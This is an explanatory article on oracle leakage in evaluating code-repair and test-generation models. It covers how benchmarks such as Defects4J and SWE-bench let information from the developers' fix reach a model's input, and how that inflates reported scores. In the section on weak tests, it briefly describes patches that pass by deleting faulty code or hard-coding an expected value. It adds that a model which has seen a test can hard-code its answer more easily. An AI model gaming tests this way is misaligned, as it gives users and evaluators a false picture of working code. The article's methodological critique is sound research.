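# Oracle leakage in evaluating code-repair models

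## Repairing code, and what is known before the fix exists

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that tries to correct faults in programs with little or no human work. A repair tool takes a faulty program, usually with some description or demonstration of what goes wrong, and produces a patch, a proposed change to the source code. The field is older than today's language models, but machine learning now dominates it. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 118 repair papers from five leading venues and found that the share involving machine learning rose from less than one in six in 2018 to more than three in four by 2023.

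Researchers mostly test repair models on old bugs because they can check the model's answer against the known fix. This risks oracle leakage, in which information derived from that fix (the oracle, or source of right answers) reaches the model's input. The score then measures performance in a situation no user will be in. The history of a single bug shows how this happens.

### One bug from report to merge

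Suppose a user of an open-source calendar library reports on Monday that a monthly event starting on 31 January appears only once. The library has a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with expected values. Every test passes on Monday because none covers the end of a month.

On Wednesday a maintainer traces the failure to `add_months`, a function two files away from the symptom. It adds one to the month and keeps the day, so 31 January becomes 31 February. The invalid date raises an error, which the calling code treats as the end of the series.

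The maintainer still has to decide what the right behavior is. The February event could fall on the 28th, or the series could skip to 31 March, and the user didn't specify which in the report. On Thursday the maintainer chooses 28 February, changes one line so that the day cannot exceed the last day of the month, and writes a test asserting that one month after 31 January 2023 is 28 February 2023. The part of a test that defines the correct result is called the oracle, and here it records a choice that nobody had made before Thursday. On Friday a colleague reviews the change and merges it into the main code with the message "Clamp day to month end in add_months".

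| Day | Event | What exists from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A user reports the failure | The report; the faulty program; its existing tests, all passing; its documentation and past history |
| Wednesday | A maintainer diagnoses it | The file, function and line at fault |
| Thursday | The maintainer writes the fix | The corrected line; the choice of 28 February; a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new |
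| Friday | A colleague merges it | The commit message, the review discussion, the link between report and patch |

The program just before the correction is the buggy version, the program just after it is the fixed version, and the developers' change from one to the other is the reference patch. A user who asks a repair model for a fix on Monday can supply only the deployment-time information, which is what the first row lists plus whatever a tool can work out by reading and running the code. Everything in the lower rows is privileged information for that request, because an experimenter has it and a deployed model would not. Someone who mines the repository a year later finds the information from all four rows together. Version control records dates, but the experimenter has to use them to keep the later information out of the experiment.

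### How a benchmark turns history into tasks

Two benchmarks, one for Java and one for Python, account for much of the evidence on repair models. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) presented a database of real faults in Java programs. Testing researchers had often used faults that they planted by hand or generated by machine, since real ones are hard to extract and reproduce. The database has since grown to 854 bugs, according to *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). Each bug has a number, and a short command retrieves either the buggy or the fixed version of the program. The usage instructions give the labels `1b` for the buggy version of a project's first bug and `1f` for the fixed version. Controlled studies of testing techniques need this access to both versions.

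SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, where users report problems as "issues" and developers submit changes as "pull requests". Jimenez and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the repository's test files. They then ran the tests and kept only candidates with at least one "fail-to-pass" test, which failed before the change and passed after it. A later subset, SWE-bench Verified, added human review. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), this review removed tasks with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests, leaving 500.

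The calendar bug would pass all the automatic filters. It might fail the human one, because the hidden test requires 28 February and the user never mentioned that date in the report.

The software that prepares the task, runs the model and scores the result is called a harness. To score a repair, it applies the model's patch to the buggy version and runs the tests. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) summarizes the standard: a task counts as resolved only if the patch passes the issue-revealing tests and the existing regression tests still pass. SWE-bench hides the issue-revealing tests from the model. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys SWE-bench's successors, which extend the approach to other languages, issues that include images, and longer and harder tasks.

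A benchmark of this kind has to include information that did not exist before the fix. It needs a fail-to-pass test to tell a repaired program from a broken one automatically, and there is no such test without the fix. Whether an experiment suffers from leakage therefore depends on which parts of the record the harness passes to the model.

### Legitimate inputs

The general definition of leakage comes from data mining. Kaufman and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), define it as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to be predicted, that should not legitimately be available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, call the paper formative. Its definition depends almost entirely on what "legitimately" means, and the most workable account of that word is based on time.

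*Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) had already set out that account. Suppose a model must predict from inputs x at time t(x), and the outcome y is settled only later, at t(x) + Δt. The data are free of leakage if every value in x is as it stood at t(x), unaffected by any later update, including the observation of y. Rosset and colleagues warn that this simple-sounding rule is often hard to follow in databases that people constantly update. They wanted to predict which companies would buy IBM products, using information up to a fixed date such as the end of 2006, and they tried adding text from the companies' websites. The websites were available only in their present form, and some mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product, apparently because the company had since bought it. The team deleted the obvious giveaway words by hand and conceded that subtler traces could remain.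 A code repository is also constantly updated, and the traces that later changes leave in it are often much more obvious.

Kaufman and colleagues add a second safeguard, which they call learn-predict separation. In code repair, this means a model may learn from past bugs and their fixes, but for a new bug it receives only the legitimate inputs and cannot see the answer until its patch is final.

Holding back part of the data for testing, the usual precaution in machine learning, does not expose leakage. As Perlich explained in an interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, the held-back data goes through the same preparation process and carries the same artificial signal. If a harness copies the location of the fix into every prompt, it does so in the held-back tasks too, so the score on them looks just as good.

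Recent work on education data states the time rule in a form that transfers well to code. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) concerns the prediction of students' results from the activity logs of online course software. An input at time t is free of leakage there if a fixed function computes it from the records dated t or earlier, and from nothing else. For repair, let I be the deployment-time information. Then a model's input x is legitimate if

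x = φ(I)

where φ is a procedure that the experimenter settles without consulting the fix for the bug in question.

The condition on φ is necessary because a program could print "line 84" with no input at all, so requiring only that x be computable from I would exclude nothing. With the condition, whether an input is legitimate depends on where its value came from. Fault localization, for example, is the task of finding the file, function or line that causes a failure. If a localization tool runs on Monday's code and reports line 84, that output is a legitimate input, but the same number is privileged if the experimenter reads it off the reference patch, a practice known as perfect fault localization.

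*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* requires the cut at time t to come before any aggregation, because a summary of the full record can retain future information even after the underlying entries are deleted. For example, if a harness ranks the calendar library's files by how often developers have changed them and only then deletes all history after Monday, the ranking still counts Thursday's edit.

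### The size of the distortion

An input can break this rule and make little difference to the score, or a great deal. Let x be the legitimate input, z the privileged addition, M the model, which turns an input into a patch, and S the score of a patch, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The distortion is

D = E[S(M(x, z))] − E[S(M(x))]

where E denotes the average over the bugs in question and over the random variation in the model's output. If a model repairs 90 of 200 bugs when its prompt includes the location of the fix, and 60 of the same 200 when it does not, D is 45% minus 30%, or 15 percentage points.

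If a paper reports only the repair rate when the model is given the bug's location, readers can't estimate the rate without it. The ranking of models may also differ between the two conditions. Suppose one model repairs 45% of the bugs with the location and 30% without it, while a rival repairs 42% with it and 36% without it. The first model scores higher in the published comparison, but the rival would repair more bugs in practice, when the location isn't provided.

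D can also be zero, for instance when a strong model finds the faulty line unaided, or negative, if the extra material distracts the model. The input is still illegitimate in both cases, because the result shows only that the leak did not measurably raise one model's score on one set of bugs, and another model may benefit from it.

The second term also depends on a choice. The experimenter has to replace the true location with something else, perhaps the whole repository or a localization tool's best guess, and each substitute produces a different score. The relevant substitute is the one the finished product would use.

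### Memorization, weak tests and scoring

In writing on program repair, "data leakage" often refers to a model's training data rather than its input. De Koning and colleagues use the phrase for the overlap between a benchmark and the text on which a model trained, and Renzullo and colleagues class memorization as one type of data leakage. A model that has memorized an answer from its training data can produce it whatever its input contains. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) summarizes the main categories of Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy of leakage, which include failing to separate training data from test data and using input features that are not legitimate for the task. Memorization belongs in the first of these categories and oracle leakage in the second.

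Memorization and prompt leakage need different remedies. Testing on bugs fixed after the model's training ended rules out memorization of those fixes, but a harness that puts the fix's location in the prompt still leaks it. Removing the location from the prompt stops that leak but does not address memorized fixes to older bugs. The formula for D does not correct for memorization either, because memorized material can raise both of its terms.

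De Koning and colleagues tried to detect memorization by rewriting buggy code without changing its behavior, for example by replacing variable names with synonyms or restructuring the control flow. They prompted seven models from 2024 and early 2025 ten times on each original bug and ten times on each rewritten one. On Defects4J, the success rates fell by between 4.1%, for GPT-4o, and 15.98%, for Llama 3.1. The effect was smaller on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023. Part of such a drop could be due to fragility, since models often fail on reworded code. However, the drops also correlated with how predictable the original benchmark text was to each model, which supports the memorization explanation because predictability is a common sign that a model has seen a text before. De Koning and colleagues treat predictability as supporting evidence, not proof.

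Weak tests also inflate scores. Suppose a model's patch for the calendar bug returns 28 February whenever it receives 31 January and changes nothing else. The patch passes Thursday's test, but a user whose event starts on 31 March still loses it in April. Repair researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" if it behaves the same as the developers' fix. De Koning and colleagues note that many plausible patches pass by deleting the faulty code or hard-coding a value. Such patches can pass without any privileged information reaching the model, because the tests are too lenient. Apicella and colleagues make the same distinction for machine learning in general, treating leakage as one possible source of bias in an evaluation. Leakage makes the problem of weak tests worse, because a model that has seen the test can hard-code its expected value far more easily.

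Using the fix to score a patch is legitimate as long as no information from the fix reaches the model. SWE-bench depends on the reference patch at every stage of its construction, but the model can still work only from information available before the fix existed. Using the fix to choose tasks is less serious than leaking it to the model. SWE-bench keeps only changes that came with tests, which narrows the population of bugs its scores apply to but gives the model no information about how to repair a particular bug.

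An evaluation can easily leak the hidden tests by accident. If the harness tells the model the results of those tests and lets it try again, the tests have become an input. A milder leak occurs when a model submits several patches and the experimenter counts a success if any of them passes. De Koning and colleagues do this with up to five patches per prompt and regard it as realistic. The method fairly measures what the model can produce, but using it to predict how well the model will work in practice assumes that a user with no failing test can recognize the good patch among the five.

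### Why the intended use decides

No list of forbidden inputs could settle every case in advance, because the same input can be legitimate for one purpose and not for another. In a 2008 competition to detect breast cancer from mammography data, Rosset and colleagues found that patient identification numbers, which should have been meaningless, predicted the disease. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had a malignancy, compared with 1.7% of the 1,044 patients with numbers above 4,000,000. The team suspected that the organizers had pooled data from different institutions. Rosset and colleagues argue that using the number broke the time rule if patients had been put in a group because they had cancer. If the groups were instead populations with different cancer rates, and the finished model would serve those same populations, they argue that the number was fair to use, though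 a direct indicator of the population would have been better.

In code repair, giving models oracle information is usually justified when a study examines one component, but not when it forecasts the performance of the whole system. De Koning and colleagues divide automated repair into localizing the fault, generating a patch and validating it. A researcher who wants to compare models on the second step alone has good reason to give them all the correct location. The result might show that a model writes a passing patch 45% of the time when given the right function, but not that it will repair 45% of the bugs that users report.

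In the study's own experiment, privileged input is harmless to one conclusion and damaging to another. Each prompt contained the faulty function, its documentation, a test that triggers the bug and the error trace from that test. For the calendar bug, Monday's user would have had neither the test nor the name of the function. The study measures how much performance changes when someone rewrites the code, and that comparison stands because the original and rewritten versions come with the same help. The absolute success rates are less reliable as a guide to practice, because they depend on help that a user may not have. The paper correctly notes that supplying the function is more realistic than supplying the exact line, as some earlier studies did, but somebody or something still has to find the function.

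Papers do not always make clear how much a repair system was told about the fault's location. Renzullo and colleagues found that one system, SequenceR, assumed perfect knowledge of the faulty line, that another, iFixR, located faults from human-written bug reports, and that most earlier evaluations did their own localization. Scores from such studies can appear in the same table even though they measure different things. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) sets a stricter standard for claims about practical value, requiring that the technique be run on defects and tests characteristic of those a developer would encounter in practice. Tests written during or after the fix are an obvious problem under this standard, because a developer starting on the repair would not have them.

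The deployment-time information depends on when the request arrives and who makes it. If the calendar library's maintainer asks the model for help on Wednesday evening, after diagnosing the bug but before writing the fix, then the name `add_months` is part of I, and a benchmark for a tool aimed at such maintainers may supply it. The choice of 28 February is not part of I, because it isn't made until Thursday.

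## Generating tests from the corrected program

The most obvious way to break the time rule is to give a tool the fixed program. Researchers have often done this when evaluating test generation, a task closely tied to repair. In the calendar example, a tool that could write a failing test from Monday's code would expose the bug and give a repair model a test to pass.

A unit test checks a small piece of a program, such as a method. Its setup code creates objects and calls methods to bring the program into some state, and its test oracle defines what should then be true. Generators can produce setup code by searching through possible calls and inputs. Test oracles are harder to generate because running the program shows only what it does, which may differ from what its developers intended. EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java, avoids this problem by recording the program's current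 behavior as the expected result. If a stack's `pop` method fails to remove anything, EvoSuite's test will assert that the stack still holds an item after one push and one pop.

### How TOGA writes a test oracle

*TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) presents a neural model designed to infer what the developers intended from the setup code, the signature of the method under test and the method's documentation comment, if there is one. The model does not receive the method's body, so it cannot copy a bug from there.

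TOGA works in two stages, each using a version of CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code and English text. A classifier first predicts whether the setup code should raise an exception. If it predicts an exception, the finished test passes only when one occurs. Otherwise, TOGA lists assertions that suit the type of the value being checked, and a second model ranks them. For a true-or-false value, there are two candidates. For a number, the candidates assert equality with one of the eight most common constants in the training data or with a value from the setup code. If the second model's confidence in its top candidate is too low, TOGA adds no assertion, and the test requires only that the code run without an exception.

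Dinella and colleagues took care to avoid leakage in the training data. For instance, they renamed the tests because a name like `testThrowsException` would reveal the answer. But the fix leaked into their evaluation on real bugs in another way.

### The original evaluation

The evaluation used Defects4J, which then held 835 bugs, and had four steps:

1. EvoSuite ran on the fixed version of each program and generated tests, complete with its own test oracles.
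2. The researchers ran those tests on the buggy version and kept the ones that failed, since a failure meant that the setup code triggered the bug.
3. They stripped out EvoSuite's test oracles and gave the setup code to TOGA, which wrote new ones.
4. They ran the finished tests on both versions. A bug counted as found if a test failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

By this count, TOGA found 57 bugs, including 30 that no other tool in the comparison found. The setup code triggered 120 bugs, so no method of writing test oracles could have found more.

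Step 4 uses the fix only for scoring, which is legitimate, but steps 1 and 2 use it to prepare the model's input. Step 1 can raise the number of bugs found, because the setup code comes from a program that already contains the correction. Step 2 mainly makes false alarms look rarer, because it removes the setup code that triggers no bug, which a developer looking for an unknown bug could not do. Step 3 also relies on the fix, to a lesser extent, because TOGA selects the variable to check based on the assertion that EvoSuite generated from the fixed version.

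The paper is inconsistent about which program version the tests came from. It states that the setup code came from the fixed versions, but then contrasts its evaluation with regression studies and describes a setting "where tests are generated on the buggy program version". That description fits the test oracles, which TOGA generated without access to the corrected code, but not the setup code.

### How setup code carries the fix

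EvoSuite searches for inputs that achieve branch coverage, meaning that each condition in the program comes out true at least once and false at least once. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, point out that a search of this kind on the fixed version may pick up information about the patch. An invented function shows how. Suppose the calendar library identifies leap years like this:

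```java
boolean isLeapYear(int year) {
    if (year % 4 == 0) return true;
    return false;
}
```

The function is wrong about 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. The fix adds a line for such years:

```java
boolean isLeapYear(int year) {
    if (year % 100 == 0 && year % 400 != 0) return false;  // the fix
    if (year % 4 == 0) return true;
    return false;
}
```

The inputs 2023 and 2024 cover every branch of the buggy version, which handles both correctly. Any other multiple of 4 could replace 2024, but only 3 of the 100 multiples of 4 in each 400-year cycle expose the bug, so a generator choosing among them at random would expose it 3% of the time. Covering every branch of the fixed version requires a year that makes the new condition true, such as 1900, and every such year exposes the bug.

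TOGA then receives setup code that calls `isLeapYear(1900)`, and it must choose whether to assert true or false. This is a real test of the model, which isn't given the function's body. But the hard part of finding this bug is choosing 1900 as the input, and the generator derived that input from the fix.

Some fixes, such as those that only correct a constant inside a calculation, add no branches. The generator then has the same branches to cover in both versions and may well produce similar inputs. The size of the distortion across a whole benchmark therefore has to be measured.

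### The measured effect

Liu and colleagues ran the same trained TOGA model on setup code from each version. EvoSuite's search is partly random, so they ran EvoSuite ten times per bug and averaged the results. They also gave TOGA all the setup code, skipping the step that kept only the code known to trigger the bug.

| Average over ten runs | Setup code from fixed versions | Setup code from buggy versions |
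|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 835 | 104.2 | 64.4 |
| Tests that reveal a bug | 288.0 | 110.7 |
| False alarms | 25,237.6 | 29,099.4 |
| Precision (share of failing tests that reveal a bug) | 1.13% | 0.38% |

Generating tests from the fixed versions inflated the number of bugs found by 61.8%. As a share of all 835 bugs, the score rose from 7.7% to 12.5%, so the distortion D is 4.8 percentage points. The model, the generator and the bugs were the same in both conditions, so the difference is a good estimate of the leak's effect.

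The original figure of 57 can't be used for the same comparison. Liu and colleagues removed duplicate tests and fixed a flaw in the original scripts that made them discard a whole class of tests if one of them failed to compile. Even with that flaw left in, they averaged 96.4 bugs with setup code from the fixed versions, and they suspect that different hardware helped EvoSuite produce better setup code. Comparing the published 57 with the more realistic 64.4 would wrongly suggest that the original score was not inflated.

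The original evaluation has two further problems unrelated to the leak, and one is its choice of metric. Dinella and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 25%, calculated as false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correctly passing tests. Developers don't inspect passing tests, so this rate is a poor measure of their workload. In the re-evaluation with buggy versions, the rate was 22.1%, yet developers would have had to check more than 260 failing tests for each one that revealed a bug. The leak roughly tripled the precision, but only to barely above 1%.

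The other problem is a missing baseline. Liu and colleagues tried a rule that needs no model, under which a test fails whenever its setup code raises an exception. With setup code from the buggy versions, this rule found 44.4 bugs, at twice TOGA's precision. TOGA found 64.4 bugs, but 39.7 of them were also found by the rule, so the neural model added only about 25. TOGA did better once Liu and colleagues ranked the failing tests by how unusual they were, using stack traces and other information available before a fix. A developer who checked the top five tests for each bug would have found 36.3 bugs with TOGA and 30.1 with the rule.

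Even the score of 64.4 depends on some privileged information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that EvoSuite ran only on the classes that the developers later patched, and that someone searching for an unknown bug would not know which ones to test. They note that the restriction could be realistic for a developer who tests only the classes changed in the latest commit.

### A replication that kept the leak

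*Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (Hossain, Filieri and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original experiment with the same 364 pieces of setup code and found the same 57 bugs. This showed that the result was reproducible, but it could not reveal the leak, which was in the reused setup code. The paper's closer analysis found that only 19 of the 57 bugs required an assertion or an expected exception that TOGA had written. For the other 38, the setup code crashed on the buggy version without TOGA's help.

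Hossain and colleagues criticized the use of fixed versions as unrealistic. They turned to mutation testing, in which researchers insert small artificial faults into a program and count how many of the altered programs, or mutants, the tests detect. They created about 51,000 mutants of 25 Java projects. Uncaught exceptions detected 20,597 of them, EvoSuite's assertions detected another 9,814, and TOGA's assertions detected only 105 more.

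But this design also starts from a correct program. EvoSuite generated its tests from stable releases that the study assumed to be free of faults, and the researchers inserted the faults afterwards, so EvoSuite's assertions recorded the right answers. If EvoSuite had generated its tests from the mutants, its assertions would have recorded the faulty behavior as correct and detected none of the faults. The result is good evidence that TOGA adds little to tests that protect working code, but it does not show how TOGA compares with EvoSuite at finding bugs that are already there.

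### Language models and the choice of version

Many newer studies ask a large language model to write the whole test and include the method's body in the prompt. If that body comes from the fixed version, it can reveal both the expected result and which input to try. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, list 16 general evaluations of language models as test generators and mark only one as using buggy code. They trace the use of correct code to older tools such as EvoSuite, whose purpose made it the natural input.

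In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, the same team (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how this choice affects the results. They had 11 language models write tests for 318 methods from Defects4J, with one set written from the buggy version and one from the fixed version. Two of the models were run both with and without extended reasoning. On average, 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code revealed the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from fixed code. This nearly threefold increase is close to the 2.6-fold increase that Liu and colleagues found for TOGA.

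In one case, a method for comparing text wrongly returned false when the same characters were stored in two different Java types. A model given the buggy code wrote a test asserting that the method returns false. When given the fixed code with the same prompt template, it wrote a test asserting that the method returns true.

Models also ranked differently depending on whether they worked from fixed or buggy code. OpenAI's o4-mini had the third-highest share of bug-revealing tests among the 13 configurations with fixed code, and the lowest with buggy code. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Plus came first with buggy code but was in the bottom four with fixed code. Models that wrote many bug-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write many tests that asserted the buggy behavior when given buggy code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code better may be more easily misled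 by it.

Models can close part of the gap without seeing the fix. The share of bug-revealing tests rose from 2.98% to 4.50% when the models first described what the buggy method was probably meant to do and then wrote tests from that description alone.

A study that guards against memorization must still choose which version of the code to show the model. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues used only tests written after 1 September 2024, so that the models could not have trained on them. Their prompts included the current source code of the methods that each test called, and before scoring they discarded any generated assertion that failed on the current code. The remaining assertions detected 43% of mutants, compared with 45% for the developers' own assertions. This result is some evidence of how well the generated assertions would catch future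 faults, but the filtering would have removed any assertion that exposed an existing bug.

The fix can leak even when the model sees no code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) gave models only written requirements for ten Defects4J bugs, but derived those requirements from the differences between the buggy and fixed versions. For the leap-year function, a requirement written this way would state the rule about century years. The study can show whether a model turns a stated requirement into a correct test oracle, which is a narrower question than whether it would find the bug.

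SWT-Bench, a benchmark for generated tests, uses the fix more safely, to evaluate the tests. According to *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026), the tests should fail before the developers' bug-fixing pull request and pass afterwards. This is legitimate as long as the test generator works from the code from before the pull request.

### The regression-testing defense

Generating tests from correct code is reasonable when the aim is to catch regressions, which are later changes that break something that used to work. The developer already has the working program when asking for the tests, so it is deployment-time information. An experiment on Defects4J can imitate this situation by treating the fixed version as the current program and the buggy version as a future mistake. Dinella and colleagues note that researchers most often use the benchmark this way.

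Such an experiment measures whether the tests would fail if somebody undid the fix. In the leap-year example, a suite that includes 1900 would catch a later edit that deleted the new line. This is useful, although future mistakes may not be reversals of old fixes.

Results from tests generated from the corrected program don't carry over to the search for existing bugs. Zhao and colleagues found that models whose tests covered more branches of correct code also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 configurations. When the models worked from buggy code, the correlation was weak. Mutation scores don't help with buggy code either, because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original program, which excludes the tests that expose its bug.

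The defense also assumes that the current code is correct. To study what happens when it isn't, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 pull requests from three Python projects and inserted faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a language model write regression tests without access to the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behavior, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. An ordinary regression-test generator discards tests that fail on the current code, so it would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real bugs may differ.

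The regression defense therefore supports claims about protecting code that already works. It justifies reading EvoSuite's 120 detected bugs, and the mutation results of Hossain and colleagues and of Molinelli and colleagues, as measures of that protection. It does not support the claim that TOGA found 57 real bugs, because Dinella and colleagues explicitly set their evaluation apart from regression testing. TOGA would also have been unnecessary for regression testing on these programs, since EvoSuite's own test oracles already detected all 120 bugs that the setup code could trigger.

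## Tests written together with the fix

Tests can leak the fix even when an experiment gives a repair tool only the buggy version of a program. Developers often write the first test that reveals a bug while they are correcting it, or afterwards. Such a future test did not exist when the user reported the bug, and its author already knew where the fault was and what the program should do. Tests that a tool generates from the fixed version carry similar information.

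### Two uses of a failing test

*A critical review on the evaluation of automated program repair systems* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the pipeline that most repair tools followed before language models. These tools needed a failing test at two steps, first to locate the fault and later to validate a patch.

For the first task, many tools use spectrum-based fault localization. They run the test suite, record which statements each test executes, and treat a statement as suspicious if it runs mainly in failing tests. A common formula, called Ochiai, gives each statement s the score

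score(s) = f(s) / √(F × (f(s) + p(s)))

where f(s) and p(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute s, and F is the total number of failing tests. The tool then tries to edit the highest-scoring statements first.

In the calendar example, Thursday's test calls `add_months` directly, so only the few statements that this call executes can score above zero. If three passing tests also execute the faulty line, its score is 1/√(1 × (1 + 3)), or 0.5. A test that imitated the user's report would create a monthly event and list its dates. It would execute the faulty line along with hundreds of other statements in several files, and any of these that fewer than three passing tests execute would rank above the faulty line. On Monday no test fails, so F is zero and the formula gives no ranking.

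The tool validates a patch by rerunning the tests and keeps it if they all pass. Monday's tests already pass on the buggy version, so an edit that changes nothing would pass them too. That edit would fail Thursday's test, but so would a patch that skips to 31 March, which the user's report did not rule out.

### Math-3 and HikariCP

Kabadi, Kong and colleagues, in *The Future Can’t Help Fix The Past* (2023), illustrate the problem with Math-3, a Defects4J bug in the Apache Commons Math library. The function `linearCombination` multiplies the matching elements of two arrays and adds up the products. It mishandled arrays with only one element, so the developers added a special case for them. They submitted a test at the same time. The key lines are:

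```java
return a[0] * b[0];                                   // in the fix
assertEquals(a[0] * b[0], linearCombination(a, b), 0d);  // in the test, abridged
```

The test calls no library function except the faulty one. Its one-element arrays meet the condition for the fix to apply, and its expected result is written as `a[0] * b[0]`, the same expression the fix returns.

How much of this information a tool gets depends on how it uses the test. Older tools such as GenProg run the tests without reading their source code, so they benefit from the test's narrow focus but cannot copy the expression, whereas a language model with the test in its prompt can.

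A bug in HikariCP, a program that manages database connections, came with a much less revealing test. The function `closeOpenStatements` should close any database statements that are still open. Its condition was `size <= 0` instead of `size > 0`, so it skipped the work whenever there were statements to close. The failing test opens a connection, creates two statements, closes the connection and checks that both statements are closed. The test never calls the faulty function directly, runs many functions that work correctly, and shares no noticeable text with the fix.

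The HikariCP test also predated the bug. It failed during continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing a program after each change. A repair tool could therefore have received the test before anyone diagnosed the bug, so the test is deployment-time information.

### How common future tests are

Most bugs in the standard Java benchmarks resemble Math-3 in this respect. Kabadi and colleagues cite the 2021 review for the finding that 381 of 395 Defects4J bugs rely on future tests, but the count first appeared in *iFixR* (Koyuncu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which shares several authors with the review. Koyuncu and colleagues examined the commits that fixed the bugs and found new tests only in 243 cases, updates to existing tests only in 76, and both in 62. Without these additions and updates, 365 of the 395 bugs had no failing test.

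In their review, Liu and colleagues extended the count to two other collections of Java bugs. They found that 1,064 of 1,130 bugs in Bugs.jar and 232 of 251 in Bears had future tests.

In *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios* (2025), Rafi, Chen and colleagues used a later and larger version of Defects4J and checked when each of 1,655 tests that trigger 809 bugs was created or modified. Developers created 55% of the tests after the bug report and modified another 22%. An earlier version of the study, *Back to the Future!* (2023), described this 77% as containing "developer knowledge" of the bug. Only 19% of the bugs had a triggering test that already existed and that nobody changed while fixing the bug.

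Some of these tests reveal far more about the fix than others. One test for the Apache Commons CLI library uses an input already mentioned in the bug report, so the user could have written much of it. In JacksonCore, a data-processing library, developers changed a hash function and then raised a test's expected count from 8,524 to 8,534 to match the new behavior. Nobody could have predicted the new count without knowing the specific fix. Of the 362 tests that developers modified after the report, five had only incidental changes, such as new formatting. The 77% is a good measure of how many tests changed too late for a user to have had them, but it doesn't measure how many reveal the fix.

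### Repairing the same bugs without future tests

Liu and colleagues removed the future tests from Defects4J and ran three repair tools with their normal fault localization. The number of correct repairs fell sharply.

| Tool | Bugs correctly fixed with future tests | Bugs correctly fixed without them |
|---|---|---|
| kPAR | 18 | 3 |
| SimFix | 34 | 2 |
| TBar | 43 | 6 |

Kabadi and colleagues summarize the last column as "fewer than 6", but TBar fixed exactly six. The higher figures come from the tools' original papers and the lower ones from the review's own runs, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. SimFix drops from second place to last, although the remaining numbers are too small for a reliable ranking.

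Much of this fall occurs because spectrum-based localization has almost no information to use without a failing test. Koyuncu and colleagues found that Ochiai ranked a faulty statement in its top ten for 140 of the 395 bugs when it had the future tests, but for only 10 when it didn't. The tools might do much better if a user supplied a failing test, even one written without knowledge of the fix.

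Koyuncu and colleagues designed iFixR to work from bug reports instead. It looks for statements whose wording resembles the report, and it uses the existing tests only to reject patches that break something else. On bugs from two Defects4J projects, iFixR produced correct patches for 21 bugs when future tests were used to validate them and 13 without those tests. But the search with future tests covered all the suspicious statements, and the search without them covered only the top 20. When both were limited to the top 20, iFixR correctly fixed 16 bugs with future tests, so the tests account for a difference of three at most.

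Future tests are still valuable for choosing among patches. Without them, iFixR gives the developer a ranked list of suggestions, many of them wrong. The full list included a correct patch for 13 bugs, but a developer who looked only at the top five suggestions would find correct patches for only eight.

Removing the future tests can also leave an old test that requires the wrong behavior. In Math-5, an existing test required the reciprocal of the complex number zero to be "not a number". The developers changed the result to infinity and updated the test. A tool using the old test suite would reject the correct patch.

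### What the author of the test knows

In a 2018 study, Just, Parnin and colleagues measured the value of the developer's knowledge by comparing two kinds of failing tests for the same bugs: tests that developers committed with their fixes and tests that users provided in bug reports. The developers' tests focused more closely on the defect. With those tests, fault localization ranked faulty statements higher and repair tools produced more correct patches. This is the most direct evidence that a future test helps through its content as well as by failing. It also suggests that an evaluation with user-provided tests would be more realistic than one with no failing test, at least for bugs whose reports contain a test.

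Rafi and colleagues instead compared two points in each bug's history. They ran fault localization on the version that Defects4J supplies, and again on the last version committed before the bug report. Their main comparison used 118 bugs whose triggering tests existed before the report but changed afterwards. They repeated it on 105 bugs whose triggering tests had not changed. The results for Ochiai were:

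| | Bugs with modified tests (118) | Bugs with unmodified tests (105) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty statement ranked first, Defects4J version | 49 | 10 |
| Faulty statement ranked first, version before the report | 3 | 2 |
| Average rank of the first faulty statement, Defects4J version | 714 | 855 |
| Average rank of the first faulty statement, version before the report | 2,965 | 2,097 |

Leakage through changes to the triggering tests can't explain all of the fall from 49 bugs to 3, because the results also became much worse for the bugs with unmodified tests. The two versions of a program may differ in many other ways. One bug in the study went unfixed for 11 months, during which other code and tests could change. A test that fails in the older version may also be unrelated to the reported bug.

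Rafi and colleagues found that developers sometimes add information outside the triggering test. For the bug Lang-57, they added set-up code that runs before every test in the same group, which made an otherwise unchanged test fail. This is also leakage. The experiment shows that localization works much worse on the code and tests available before the bug report, but the study doesn't estimate how much of the difference comes from knowledge of the fix, including knowledge added this way.

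The study's preprint gives the change in average rank as 415% and the final paper gives it as about 76%, but both percentages describe the same change from 714 to 2,965.

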